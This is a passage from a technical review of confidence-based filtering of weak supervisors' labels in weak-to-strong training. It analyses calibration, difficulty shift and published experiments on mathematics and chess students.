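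The lifespan results give a rough estimate of how the hard-easy effect changes a filter with a fixed cutoff. Between the two extremes, accuracy rises by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, or about 0.56 points of confidence per point of accuracy. If confidence rises linearly with accuracy between those extremes, it equals accuracy at about 66%. The models are overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

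With perfect calibration, a 60% cutoff would keep the cases that the supervisor gets right at least 60% of the time. The next table shows the accuracy that this cutoff corresponds to for the models in the lifespan test. The last two columns are approximations based on each group's average confidence and accuracy and the strength of its hard-easy effect. All three columns leave out the scatter of individual scores.

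| Confidence cutoff | Lowest accuracy that passes, all 11 models | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | everything passes | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 29% | 62% |
| 70% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| 80% | 91% | nothing passes | 86% |

At the lower cutoffs, a filter on the chat models' confidence would keep many cases that it would exclude if the models were calibrated. At the highest cutoff, 80%, it would instead discard cases that the models label correctly 85% of the time, because they are underconfident about them. So the hard-easy effect on its own lets in extra hard cases only when the cutoff is below the point where the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

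In practice, hard cases can pass much higher cutoffs because scores vary from case to case, and some hard cases get far more confidence than average. Many models are also overconfident in general, which raises the crossing point. Llama 3's answers in expert chemistry, for example, had an average confidence of around 80%, so most of them would probably pass a 70% cutoff. If confidence matched accuracy, no more than 30% of the answers that passed would be wrong, but about 69% of all the answers were wrong.

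In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the supervisor was right on 90% of the 500 easy questions, 60% of the 300 medium ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones, or 67% overall. If the supervisor were calibrated, so that its confidence on each question matched its accuracy at that difficulty level, a 55% cutoff would keep the 800 easy and medium questions, remove all the hard ones and raise label accuracy to 79%. If its confidence instead followed the line for the chat models, it would be about 76% on easy questions, 68% on medium ones and 58% on hard ones. All 1,000 questions would pass the cutoff, and label accuracy would stay at 67%.

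With the second supervisor, the filter keeps all 200 hard questions, but 160 of them have wrong labels. Poor calibration can therefore reduce the difficulty shift while letting through the wrong labels the filter is meant to remove. If the retained set has many hard cases, the supervisor may be overconfident about them.

### Why a top-n rule depends on the ranking

A top-n rule uses only the order of the scores. In the example, both supervisors rank easy questions above medium ones and medium above hard, so the rule keeps the same 500 easy questions for both. If the scores are too high or too close together but stay in the same order, the rule removes the same hard cases as it would with perfect calibration.

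Noise harms the filter when it changes the order of the scores, which happens more often when the scores are close together. The average scores for easy and hard questions are 70 points apart for the calibrated supervisor and only about 19 points apart for the other. Suppose individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one hard and one easy question were chosen at random, the hard one would score higher about once in 2,000 comparisons for the first supervisor and nearly once in five for the second.

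There is a simple way to estimate the cost of a noisy ranking. If the relation between confidence and true accuracy is linear and both follow a normal distribution, then

gain in label accuracy = r × gain from a perfect ranking

where r is the correlation between confidence and true accuracy. In the lifespan test, r averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. So a top-n filter would achieve about 94% of the possible improvement with a typical reasoning model and about half of it with a typical chat model. Since the improvement comes from keeping easier cases, as the last section derived, the noisier ranking also produces only about half of the difficulty shift.

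Confidence probably ranks answers less accurately on ordinary questions, where the difficulty is less obvious. In Moran and Whiting's seven comparisons, a model's own confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 47% and 73% of the time. The text that the models wrote while judging their confidence contained some of the information their judgments missed. A simple classifier that counted features of this text, such as hedging words and self-corrections, predicted success better than the models' own judgments on three of the six benchmarks.

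Rounding also creates ties. The chat models in the lifespan test gave confidence in multiples of 5% about 91% of the time, so large groups of labels would have the same score. If the limit of n falls inside such a group, the filter has to select among those labels at random or by some other rule.

### One correction for every level

A common way to fix poor calibration is to measure how often the supervisor is right at each level of stated confidence, using examples with ground-truth labels, and replace its scores with those rates. The new scores can be accurate on average but still wrong at every level of difficulty.

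Suppose a supervisor reports 80% confidence on each of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 95 of the easy ones and 45 of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the correction lowers its confidence from 80% to 70%. That matches its accuracy across all 200 questions, but it is 25 points too low for the easy ones and 25 points too high for the hard ones. For the easy questions, the correction has increased the error from 15 points to 25.

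A correction that uses only the score cannot separate the two groups, because their scores are the same. A correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change which examples a top-n filter keeps.

Attempts to train people out of overconfidence may have had a similar problem. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, note that few methods had worked, and suspect that those that did gave people instructions to follow without improving their sense of how much they knew. Someone who has only learned to report lower confidence will be better calibrated on hard questions but worse on easy ones.

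The result also depends on the mix of questions used to fit the correction. If the sample above had contained 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the supervisor would have been right 90% of the time, and the correction would have raised its confidence from 80% to 90%. Its confidence on the hard questions would then be 45 points too high, compared with 35 before the correction. A correction fitted mostly on easy cases can therefore make a filter less safe on hard ones.

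Methods with formal guarantees have the same limit if the guarantee covers only the average. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which widens a model's ranges by a factor estimated from examples with known answers. In most cases this brought the share of ranges containing the truth close to the intended 95%. That share is an average over all questions of one type, so the ranges could still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. The calibrated cutoff of Uzunoğlu and colleagues likewise limits the error rate of the retained set as a whole. In the earlier example, 90% of all retained labels were correct, but only 40% of those for hard questions were.

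Correcting each difficulty level separately would solve this in principle, but it requires a way to tell a case's level before anyone knows the right answer, and enough ground-truth labels at every level. By the formula for the calibrated cutoff, with a 5% risk of error, 500 ground-truth labels leave a margin of about 5 percentage points, but 20 leave a margin of 27. Hard cases usually have the fewest ground-truth labels because they are the hardest to check.

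## What happens to the training set and the student as the filter gets stricter?

Shi and colleagues raised the cutoff of a confidence filter in steps, recorded how the retained questions changed, and trained a new student at each step. On competition mathematics, the students first got better as the cutoff rose and then got worse, and one ended up no better than its supervisor.

### The experiment

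The experiments used two pairs of open models, with Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B. The training questions were 7,000 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 6,000 harder problems from MATH.

The supervisor answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. A 100% cutoff therefore kept a question only if all ten answers agreed. The student then trained on the supervisor's reasoning and final answers.

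### Easier questions and different topics

The average difficulty level of the MATH problems fell from 3.48 out of 5 before filtering to 2.66 at the strictest cutoff, as the share of problems at levels 4 and 5 shrank and the share at levels 1 and 2 grew. The shift in how hard the problems were for the supervisor was probably larger, because the rated levels only loosely match how hard problems are for a model.

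The mix of topics changed too. Counting and probability made up 10.79% of the original questions but only 4.31% of those that passed the strictest filter. By the coverage formula, questions on this topic passed at about 40% of the overall rate. The shares of several other small topics also fell.

Label accuracy rose with the cutoff, as intended. Shi and colleagues plot accuracy on an axis that starts at 75%, so the plot almost certainly describes GSM8K, where the Llama supervisor gets 74.8% of test questions right. The supervisor gets 23.8% right on MATH, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of the labels retained for that dataset.

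### Student accuracy at each cutoff

The table shows the percentage of test questions that each student answered correctly.

| Training labels | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, MATH | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 27.2 | 16.8 | 75.2 | 62.4 |
| 30% cutoff | 27.2 | 21.2 | 79.4 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 29.8 | 19.6 | 79.5 | 71.0 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 | 79.0 | 69.7 |
| 60% | 31.4 | 15.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
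| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 | 80.3 | 71.1 |
| 80% | 33.2 | 15.0 | 80.1 | 69.1 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 | 80.1 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 22.6 | not reported | 78.2 | 67.6 |
| Ground-truth labels | 33.2 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 75.7 |
| *Supervisor's own accuracy* | 23.8 | 11.4 | 74.8 | 48.4 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For Llama 3 on MATH, the main text gives 18.2% without a filter and, in one place, 34.0% at the best cutoff, but only the appendix figures match the paper's values for performance gap recovered.

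On MATH, the Llama student improved from 27.2% with all the labels to 34.4% at a 70% cutoff, a gain of 36 questions on a test of 500. It scored 32.6% at the second-strictest cutoff and 22.6% when all ten answers had to agree. That final score was about equal to the supervisor's 23.8%, only six questions lower. The drop in the last step was 50 questions, too many to be explained by chance in which questions were on the test.

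The DeepSeek student did best with a 30% cutoff, the lowest tried, so a looser filter might have worked better. With cutoffs of 60% or higher, it did no better than with no filter, and at 90% it scored 12.0%, barely above its supervisor. The best cutoff for one pair of models didn't help the other. Finding the best cutoff requires ground-truth labels, and Shi and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

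Some of the DeepSeek students were also retested on the full MATH test of 5,000 questions. Accuracy fell from 20.0% at the 30% cutoff to 16.8% at 50%, a difference of 156 questions, so the decline was not limited to the smaller test of 500 questions. The best filtered student had beaten the student trained on ground-truth labels by 1.6 points on the smaller test, but the two were practically equal on the full test.

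Strictness mattered much less on GSM8K. The Llama student scored between 79.0% and 80.3% at cutoffs from 30% to 90%, and even with the strictest filter it scored 3 points higher than with no filter. The DeepSeek student fell 3.6 points from its peak but also stayed well above its unfiltered score. The Llama student recovered 99% of the performance gap, but the whole gap was only 5.6 points.

On three classification tasks outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues found that filtering changed student accuracy by about 1 point at most, with no collapse at cutoffs of up to 90%. The tasks were answering science questions, spotting paraphrases and judging whether a claim about fairness is reasonable. Confidence was measured by the supervisor's output probabilities.

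### A second pass over the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard and varied questions, and they propose a way to recover some of them. The student is usually better than its supervisor after the first round of training, so they have it answer each discarded question repeatedly. If the share of responses giving the most common answer passes a second cutoff, they add the question and that answer to the retained set. They then go back to the original strong model and train it on the combined set.

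This partly reverses the difficulty shift, raising the average level to about 3.2 at most, compared with 3.48 in the original questions.

The next table shows the Llama student's accuracy on GSM8K. For each first cutoff, the researchers tried four second cutoffs and compared the best result with that of a student trained on all the new labels.

| First cutoff | First pass only | Second pass, best of four cutoffs | Second pass, average of four | Second pass, no filter |
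|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 79.6 |

Adding all the new labels hurt in three cases and made no difference in the fourth, so the second filter seems necessary. With it, all 16 students beat their first-pass versions, but the gains are small. The best students answer 9 to 25 more test questions correctly than in the first pass, and choosing the best of four cutoffs after seeing the test scores makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over the four cutoffs, the improvement is between 0.4 and 1.1 points.

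For Llama 3 on MATH, the second pass usually lowered the students' accuracy. Only 4 of the 15 combinations of cutoffs beat the first pass, and the students lost about 1 point on average. The improvement the paper highlights, from 34.4% to 35.2%, amounts to four more test questions answered correctly.

The best evidence that a second pass helps is the DeepSeek retest on 5,000 questions, where nine of ten combinations improved on the first pass. The gains were largest after a first cutoff of 50%, which had been too strict for that supervisor. The student's accuracy rose from 16.8% to between 18.4% and 20.5%, depending on the second cutoff. A third pass, tried only with DeepSeek, added at most 11 correct answers on GSM8K and three on the 500-question MATH test.

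The second pass also makes the training set larger, restores some of the missing topics and brings in labels from a better model, so even where it works, the hard questions may not be the reason.

### Did losing the hard questions cause the decline?

The stricter filter may have hurt the student most on hard problems, but the experiment can't show this because Shi and colleagues report only each student's overall accuracy, not its accuracy at each difficulty level. The Llama student's drop at the 100% cutoff could have come from the hardest problems or been spread evenly over all of them. The change in topics also makes the drop hard to interpret, since a student that saw little counting and probability might do badly even on easy questions about them.

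The size of the retained set is probably the biggest complication. The paper doesn't report how many questions passed each cutoff, but the supervisors' accuracy gives a rough upper limit. If the Llama supervisor is right on about 24% of the 6,000 MATH questions, it produces about 1,400 correct labels, so a retained set with 90% correct labels can contain at most about 1,600 questions. The limit for the DeepSeek supervisor is about 760. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because the most common of ten answers is usually more accurate than a single answer.

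A smaller set also means less training. Shi and colleagues trained on each set twice in batches of 128 examples, so the model got about 94 updates from 6,000 questions but only 12 from 760. The students started as raw pretrained models, so a student with very few updates may not have learned to format its answers properly. The paper gives no scores for the students before training, so it is hard to tell whether training on the most strictly filtered set made them worse or just taught them very little.

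The size of the training set could also explain why the curves are flatter on GSM8K. The Llama supervisor gets about three-quarters of those questions right, so a strict filter can still keep thousands of correct labels.

In a similar experiment, described in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers to MATH problems, pairing popular answers with unpopular ones. Raising the vote cutoff from 10% to 70% cut the training set from about 6,700 pairs to fewer than 700. The researchers suspect that the smaller set had too few pairs and too little variety to train the model well.

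Another possibility is that the student learns little from unanimous answers. In *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026) trained a model on its own programs and discarded problems on which the programs behaved too differently from one another. They also discarded problems on which all the programs behaved identically, because their method learns from differences between programs. They reasoned that the model had either mastered these problems or was making the same mistake every time. A 100% vote cutoff keeps only questions with unanimous answers. If even the weak supervisor has mastered them, the strong student probably has too.

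The effect of difficulty also depends on the size of the training set. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with reference solutions, using seven ranges of difficulty, measured by solution length, and eight set sizes from 1,000 to 128,000. For a given size, problems of intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose as the set grew. In a related test, removing the hardest tenth of the problems helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large.

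They explain this as a tradeoff between two kinds of error. A model trained on a few very hard problems doesn't learn them well, while a model trained on easy problems learns those but struggles with harder ones. More data reduces the first kind of error much more than the second. To test this explanation, they generated artificial problems with a known number of steps and reported results at each difficulty. Training on easy problems made models better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, while training on too few hard problems made them worse at everything.

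This supports Shi and colleagues' idea that training on easy questions can damage performance on hard ones. But it also suggests that easier questions are the better choice when few remain, so the collapse at the strictest cutoff may be due more to the small number of questions than to how easy they were.

Removing hard questions can even improve results on hard questions. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small models by rewarding correct answers to MATH problems, using either all five difficulty levels or only levels 1 to 3. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the easier set did better on level 4 (29.0% against 24.9%) and level 5 (14.9% against 12.5%). Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set, gave worse results than training on the full set, so the advantage doesn't come from using fewer problems.

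The researchers think such small models rarely solve the hardest problems during training and so get no useful signal from them. They expect the result to reverse for models of 70 billion parameters or more, the size of Shi and colleagues' students. Still, the result shows that when a training set loses hard questions, the student doesn't necessarily get worse at them.

### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

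The experiment needs to train one student on a set that resembles the output of a strict filter, and each of the others on a set that differs from that one in a single respect. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Training set | Questions | Mix of levels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a strict filter | 1,000 | Easier, as after filtering | 90% |
| Harder questions | 1,000 | Original | 90% |
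| More questions | 6,000 | Easier, as after filtering | 90% |
| More wrong labels | 1,000 | Easier, as after filtering | 25% |

Comparing the first two students would show the effect of difficulty. Both training sets should have the same share of each topic, and 90% of the labels should be correct at every difficulty level. If only the overall accuracy matched, most of the hard questions could still have wrong labels. Because the best difficulty depends on the amount of data, researchers should repeat this comparison at several training set sizes.

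Label accuracy is easy to set in a test where the right answers are known. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, replaced correct solutions with wrong ones in steps of 10%, from none to all. In their results, the kind of error also mattered. When two supervisors both gave wrong final answers about 90% of the time, the students' scores on MATH differed by 12 points, apparently because one supervisor's solutions contained more faulty steps. The wrong solutions should therefore come from the same supervisor at every accuracy level, with a similar share of faulty steps. The correct solutions should also share a single source, but it can't be the weak supervisor, which would have few correct solutions to the hardest questions.

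Sorting questions by how often the supervisor solves them would be better than sorting by official level, because the filter responds to how hard a question is for the supervisor. Shi and colleagues collected ten answers per question, and checking these against the known solutions would give this rate.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Liu and colleagues varied size and difficulty separately, but used reference solutions instead of weak labels. Yadav and colleagues matched the set size and reported results by level, but also used known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used weak labels in their chess comparison and matched the difficulty of two sets, but reported results for all puzzles together. Kordi and colleagues provide a good model for reporting. They divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained on one group at a time and tested on the others. The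 benefit of training generally shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before training.

Comparing results by level also requires a larger test. A 500-question test split evenly into five levels has 100 questions per level. At about 20% accuracy, two students' scores on one level would have to differ by around 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions per level, a difference of 3.5 points would be enough.

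## Why do some students trained on easier, filtered labels still do well?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a filter that removed nearly all the hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, yet their students did almost as well as students trained on an equal number of ground-truth labels. In chess, several students did even better. This is the strongest published evidence that a large difficulty shift doesn't have to harm the student, though some results in the same study suggest harm.

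The study made 21 such comparisons across general knowledge, mathematics and chess. The filtered labels were significantly better in five, significantly worse in seven and not clearly different in nine. The tests are lenient because each one checks only for a difference in the direction the scores already showed.

### A filter that sees the answer

The filter is the small network described earlier, which scores each label from the supervisor's hidden state. In one chess test, it ranked a correct label above an incorrect one 96% of the time when it used the hidden state from after the supervisor had written its move. The figure was 74% when it used the state from just before the move, which reflected only the puzzle. The filter's scores therefore depend on the answer as well as the difficulty of the question, so it could in principle identify correct labels for hard questions.

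### Nearly all the hard problems disappear

The mathematics problems came from *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of problems from competitions around the world. Its difficulty scale runs to 10. Some ratings come from a website for competition mathematics, and GPT-4o rated the remaining problems by comparing them with rated examples. On the easier half of the scale, the ratings correspond fairly well to how often models fail. GPT-4o solved 88% of the problems in the lowest group and 21% of those rated around 5.

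The table shows what the filter kept when the supervisor had 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters. A label counts as right if either the answer-matching software or a judging model accepted it.

| Rated difficulty | Problems | 1.7B supervisor: kept | Kept labels that were right | 8B supervisor: kept | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 (71%) | 80% | 261 (78%) | 85% |
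| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 (31%) | 67% | 146 (43%) | 73% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 (9%) | 65% | 44 (20%) | 70% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 (4%) | 19% | 57 (6%) | 42% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 (1.6%) | 21% | 53 (6%) | 45% |
| All | 2,749 | 416 (15%) | 69% | 561 (20%) | 72% |

Problems rated 4 or higher made up 67% of this pool but only 12% of the set kept with the smaller supervisor. That set included 51 of them, 10 with correct labels. With the 8B supervisor, 110 were kept and 48 had correct labels, which is better but still a small share of the 1,847 problems. A stronger supervisor didn't always keep more of them, since a 4B model kept 157, with 70 labeled correctly. The table leaves out another 1,679 problems in the benchmark, presumably because nearly all are rated 6 or higher.

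The network may have judged the hard problems badly because its training set, MATH, had few like them. Gao and colleagues place MATH at about level 2 on their scale.

### The mathematics students

The students trained by reinforcement learning. Each student wrote several solutions to each problem, and training rewarded those whose final answer matched the label. The students then took the AIME, an American math competition whose 15 questions get steadily harder.

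The table gives the percentage of AIME questions each student answered correctly.

| Supervisor and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Most confident labels | Trained filter | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B, 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B, 8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B, 8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

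The smallest supervisor solved only 4.3% of AIME questions, so a student that reaches 22.0% after training on its labels has done well. Students trained on ground-truth labels scored about 1 point higher in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in the first and last rows.

Selecting by the supervisor's own confidence did no better than random selection in two of the four rows. The good results came mainly from the trained filter, and a simpler confidence filter may not match them.

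The random sets also leaned towards easy problems, because the researchers drew more heavily from difficulty levels on which the model was more accurate to make the sets more stable. No student trained on weak labels with the original mix of difficulties, so the experiment can't show how much the shift towards easier problems hurt performance.

The test was harder than most of the training problems. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, the source of many of the difficulty ratings, places AIME questions between about 2 and 7, while 83% of the problems retained with the smallest supervisor had ratings below 3. But the student's score of 22% is only 3.3 questions out of 15, up from 1.6 before training. The whole gain could have come from the opening questions, which the wiki rates between 2 and 3.5. The study reports only the overall score, not the results for each question number that would show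 whether this happened.

The training method may also have limited the damage from wrong labels on hard problems. If a student never arrives at the supervisor's wrong answer, none of its solutions earns a reward and it learns nothing from the problem, whereas a student trained to copy the answer would learn the mistake.

Earlier research found that Qwen models, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues used, can improve at mathematics even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. They therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama 3.1 student and a small Gemma supervisor, keeping 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems. The student started at 45.8%. It fell to 43.0% with random weak labels and rose to 51.1% with filtered ones, close to the 51.7% it reached with ground-truth labels. By these scores, filtering recovered about 90% of the gain from ground-truth labels, slightly less than the 92.2%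 reported in the paper. The benefit of filtering is therefore not limited to Qwen, though the paper doesn't break down these 500 problems by difficulty.

### The chess students

Each student trained on 50,000 chess puzzles to copy the labeled move. The two supervisors were a Qwen model that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles and an OLMo model that solved 28.5%. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

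| Student | Random weak labels | Trained filter | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo 13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The filter chose lower-rated puzzles than random selection or selection by the supervisor's confidence did. It still produced the best students at four of the five Qwen sizes, and those students did significantly better than ones trained on ground truth. The paper plots the ratings but doesn't give the averages, so it's hard to say how much easier the filtered puzzles were.

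The scores for random labels call for some caution. If the training puzzles were like the test puzzles, about 93% of the Qwen supervisor's random labels were wrong. Yet the 14B student trained on them came within 2 points of the one trained on correct moves. The untrained models scored zero, often because they couldn't produce a valid move in the required form, so they could learn something useful even from bad labels. The percentages look high because the paper measures recovery from that zero. It reports 78% for the OLMo 7B student, but the figure is 52% when measured from the supervisor's score, as in the standard performance gap recovered metric.

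### Why did the larger OLMo students fall behind?

The two larger OLMo students scored about 41% with filtered labels, compared with 53% and 55% with ground truth. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this gap to the OLMo family being less reliable at chess. That may be true of the supervisor, but these students were the best in the experiment when trained on ground-truth labels.

Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap very well. About 93% of the OLMo supervisor's retained labels were correct, close to Qwen's 95%. If the OLMo supervisor's random labels were about as accurate as its test answers, filtering more than tripled label accuracy but improved the two students by only 3 to 4 points. Training on ground truth, with a normal mix of puzzles, added another 12 to 13 points.

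These students may have been ready to learn from the hard puzzles that the filter removed. Or the remaining 7% of labels may have contained a pattern of mistakes that the students copied, as happened in the synthetic experiments by Burns and colleagues. A student may copy a model from its own family more easily. Replacing the supervisor's moves in the OLMo retained set with correct ones would help separate these explanations, but the researchers ran this test only for Qwen. If the students still scored about 41%, the choice of puzzles would be the cause.

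### Was it the easier puzzles or the better labels?

The difficulty-matched control mentioned earlier bears on this question. To build it, the researchers sorted the puzzles retained from the Qwen supervisor into rating bands and calculated the share in each. They then drew puzzles at random with the same easy mix of ratings and kept the supervisor's moves, right or wrong.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with ground-truth ones. The table shows student accuracy for both tests alongside the earlier results.

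| Student | Random puzzles, weak labels | Easy mix, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, weak labels | Filtered puzzles, ground truth | Ordinary ground-truth set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 39.9 |

The easy mix helped the two smaller students by 2.7 points each. That accounts for most of the filter's advantage over random labels for the 1.7B student and about a third of it for the 4B student. The two larger students did slightly worse with the easy mix, so easier puzzles can't explain why filtering helped them.

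According to the paper, labels in the control were about as accurate as those in the random set. But if the supervisor is better at lower-rated puzzles, an easier mix should have made the labels more accurate. Some of the smaller students' gain could then have come from better labels. This also makes the larger students' results more worrying, because they did worse with labels that were probably at least as good.

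The last two columns come closer to isolating the effect of puzzle choice, since both sets have the same number of examples and only ground-truth labels. Accuracy with the filtered puzzles was 1.8 points higher for the 1.7B student and 3.7 points higher for the 14B student, but about 1 point lower for the other two. Losing many of the harder puzzles therefore did little harm to these students' overall accuracy and sometimes coincided with a gain.

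The 14B student did worse with the easy mix but better with the filtered puzzles, even though the ratings were matched. The filter must select for something besides rating, perhaps certain themes or types of position.

### The other explanations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the easier mix as an implicit "easy-first curriculum". But a curriculum normally moves on to harder material, and training only on the retained set does not.

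The researchers also suggest that some labels marked wrong were good moves. Stockfish, a chess engine, often rated the supervisor's move higher than the official answer. Some of these moves probably come from puzzles that end in checkmate on the next move. Such puzzles can have several solutions, any of which should count, according to the puzzle database's rule quoted in the Lichess forum thread *Blind mode tutorial*. Replacing the disputed moves, about 5% of the labels, lowered student accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. The researchers conclude that these alternative moves help, but that most of the benefit comes from which puzzles the filter selects.

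Their remaining explanation is that filtering could make learning more stable. Gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the student, pointed in more similar directions for the filtered examples than for the other sets. But easy, similar puzzles might produce the same measurement, so the finding may reflect the loss of variety as much as a separate benefit.

In another of the study's experiments, each trained student supervised the next, larger one. The 14B model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly and 40.0% when it was trained on ground truth. A better supervisor should be able to label harder puzzles correctly, so the chain might recover some that the first filter discarded. The paper doesn't give the puzzle ratings at each step.

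### What "as good as ground truth" means here

The ground-truth students trained on correct labels for the same number of examples as the filtered students, not for the whole pool. In mathematics, that was a few hundred problems from a benchmark of 4,428. Matching the ground-truth students' score shows that filtered labels were nearly as useful as the same number of correct ones, but not that the filtered students learned everything they could have learned from the discarded problems.

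In chess, the researchers tested how the number of training examples affects the two smaller students. With ground-truth labels, the 4B student solved 4.0% of the test puzzles after training on 5,000 examples, 28.4% after 10,000, 38.7% after 25,000 and 36.3% after 50,000. More examples of the same kind might not have helped that student. The study has no such results for the larger students or for mathematics.

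The filter could be strict because chess puzzles are plentiful. A supervisor that is right 6.9% of the time would need to label roughly 690,000 puzzles to produce the correct moves in the Qwen retained set, which is feasible because Lichess offered more than 6 million puzzles for download in July 2026. The number of training examples therefore stayed fixed however many the filter rejected, whereas in the earlier experiments by Shi and colleagues, where accuracy fell under strict cutoffs, a stricter filter meant a smaller training set.

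Neither the main results nor the appendices give student accuracy by puzzle rating, so the overall gains could hide losses on hard puzzles. Suppose the 14B student trained on ground truth solved 10% of the hardest quarter of the puzzles and 50% of the rest. The 14B student trained on filtered labels could solve only 5% of the hardest quarter and still reach 44.1% overall by solving about 57% of the rest. This breakdown is invented, but the published results don't rule it out.

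### What the error guarantee covers

The calibrated cutoff described earlier kept 16.1% of the chess puzzles at a target error rate of 10%. About 470 of the 3,000 puzzles with ground-truth labels used in the calculation passed the cutoff. With an accepted risk of 10%, a sample of that size needs a safety margin of about 5 percentage points, so the cutoff qualifies only if at most about 5% of the labels that pass are wrong.

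Strictly, this guarantee applies only to a cutoff fixed in advance. The researchers tried up to 3,000 cutoffs on the same puzzles, so one may look safe by luck. The standard correction divides the accepted risk by the number of attempts, which raises the margin for a sample of 470 to more than 10 points. With that correction, no cutoff could meet the target, and the lowest error rate they could guarantee was 15.1%. They suggest trying fewer cutoffs, or choosing the cutoff on one set of puzzles and checking it on another. The error rate on separate puzzles did stay below 10%.

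Even a fully valid guarantee would limit only the average error rate. On Omni-MATH, 31% of the smallest supervisor's retained labels were wrong overall, but about 80% were wrong on problems rated 4 or higher for difficulty. The guarantee also doesn't require the filter to keep any hard cases. A filter could drop all of them and still meet the target, and dropping them would usually make the target easier to meet.

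## Do other training methods that keep only trusted answers lose hard cases too?

Other training methods lose hard cases too, but for different reasons. In rejection sampling and self-improvement, the model often produces no correct answer to keep. Image classifiers may label hard images correctly but with too little confidence to pass the cutoff. Reinforcement learning from majority votes keeps the hard questions, but often trains the model toward wrong answers.

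### Rejection sampling: no correct answer to keep

In rejection sampling, a model writes several worked solutions to each question, and only those that reach the known final answer enter the training set. Every kept answer is therefore correct, although the reasoning behind it may not be.

If the model solves a question with probability p on each of k attempts, the question contributes kp solutions on average, and the chance that it contributes none is (1 − p)^k. With eight attempts, a question the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven solutions, while a question it solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of contributing none.

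*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset that includes new GPT-3.5 solutions to the MATH training questions. Level 5, the hardest level, had the most questions in the original data. But 51.1% of those questions had no new solution, and level 5 accounted for only 10.5% of all new solutions.

More attempts can fill much of this gap. A 7-billion-parameter math model solved 90% of the questions in a MATH test at least once when given more than 100 attempts at each. Tong and colleagues therefore kept sampling until they had 40 correct solutions per question. In a second version, they collected more solutions for harder questions, up to 192 each. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for students trained on these sets and for students trained on about the same number of solutions from ordinary rejection sampling.

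| Student | Ordinary sampling | Equal number per question | More for harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

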